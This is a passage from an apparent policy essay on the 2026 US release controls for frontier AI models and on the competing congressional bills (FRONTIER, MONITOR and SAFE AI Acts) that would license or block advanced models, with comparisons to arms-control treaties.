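The government did affect development in two small ways. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models, presumably including researchers who would have used them in their work. An exemption two weeks later let them use Mythos 5. The August framework reportedly limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. If that limit covers the developer's own researchers, it resembles the waiting period that Amodei has proposed. However, officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch, so a company could use a model internally for months before submitting it.

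Regulators would need to know much more about companies' internal work before they could license development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This would give the US government information about development, the part of the race that its release controls did not cover.

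### What an international scheme would change

The most important difference is that the American controls bound nobody outside the United States. They gave China no assurance that the United States was holding back, and China made no promise in return. It is therefore still unclear whether mutual licensing would calm the two governments. It is also unclear whether an exclusive American licence would provoke China, because the controls were too brief and mild to give anyone a lasting lead.

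Nineteen days is long enough to fix a safety filter but not to build a data centre, recruit a research team abroad or develop a training method that a rule doesn't cover. Navies took years to build cruisers up to the Washington treaty's limit. If release controls lasted five years, there would be time for both the extra investment that critics fear and the workarounds that supporters of licensing associate with bans.

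The American scheme is also a poor guide because its threshold is classified. Nvidia could design a chip just below an export limit because the limit was public, but a developer can't aim for a threshold it doesn't know. If a developer happened to stop just short of the threshold, outside researchers couldn't tell. A treaty would probably have to publish its thresholds, because each country would want to check them, so it would face more deliberate attempts to stay just below them than the American scheme did.

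A secret standard would also damage trust between rivals. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the June order was a security measure, a punishment or both. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government may have had a legitimate reason to restrict Mythos, but doesn't think this administration has earned the benefit of the doubt. Beijing would be far less willing to trust American inspectors who blocked a Chinese model without explaining why.

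The episode is better evidence about enforcement. A government can have a closed model withdrawn worldwide within a day if the company that runs it obeys. An international agency could probably do the same through national authorities, provided the model's weights had never left the company's computers.

### The bills before Congress

Congress now has to decide whether to replace this improvised system with a law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, was public by that day (Baeza Garcia (2026), *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but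 also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that had become the most serious by early December: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

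The FRONTIER Act would place the fewest requirements on developers because it sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. It could make approval more predictable if the regulator published its criteria and let companies appeal. Companies would then have less reason to seek favor with officials. But if any developer that passed the review could get approval, the law would not limit the number of approvals. If it controlled only release, companies would also remain free to race to train models.

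The SAFE AI Act goes further into development. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It is also the only one of the three that would directly target the speed of the race, by letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. That limit would apply even to models that companies hadn't released. To enforce it, officials would need a measure of capability that companies couldn't easily game.

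Companies are already trying to shape the result. OpenAI wants a national standard that replaces state laws, according to Gao, while Anthropic has called for mandatory tests and a government power to block risky models. But in October, a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. This is an early example of a likely licence holder supporting regulation in public while lobbying over the terms of its own licence.

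Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law. If the best score on Epoch's index kept rising by 14 points a year, it would gain 21 points in that time, about four times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. Companies would also know well in advance when a limit on capability growth might begin, which would give them reason to complete their largest training runs first, as France and China did with their last nuclear tests.
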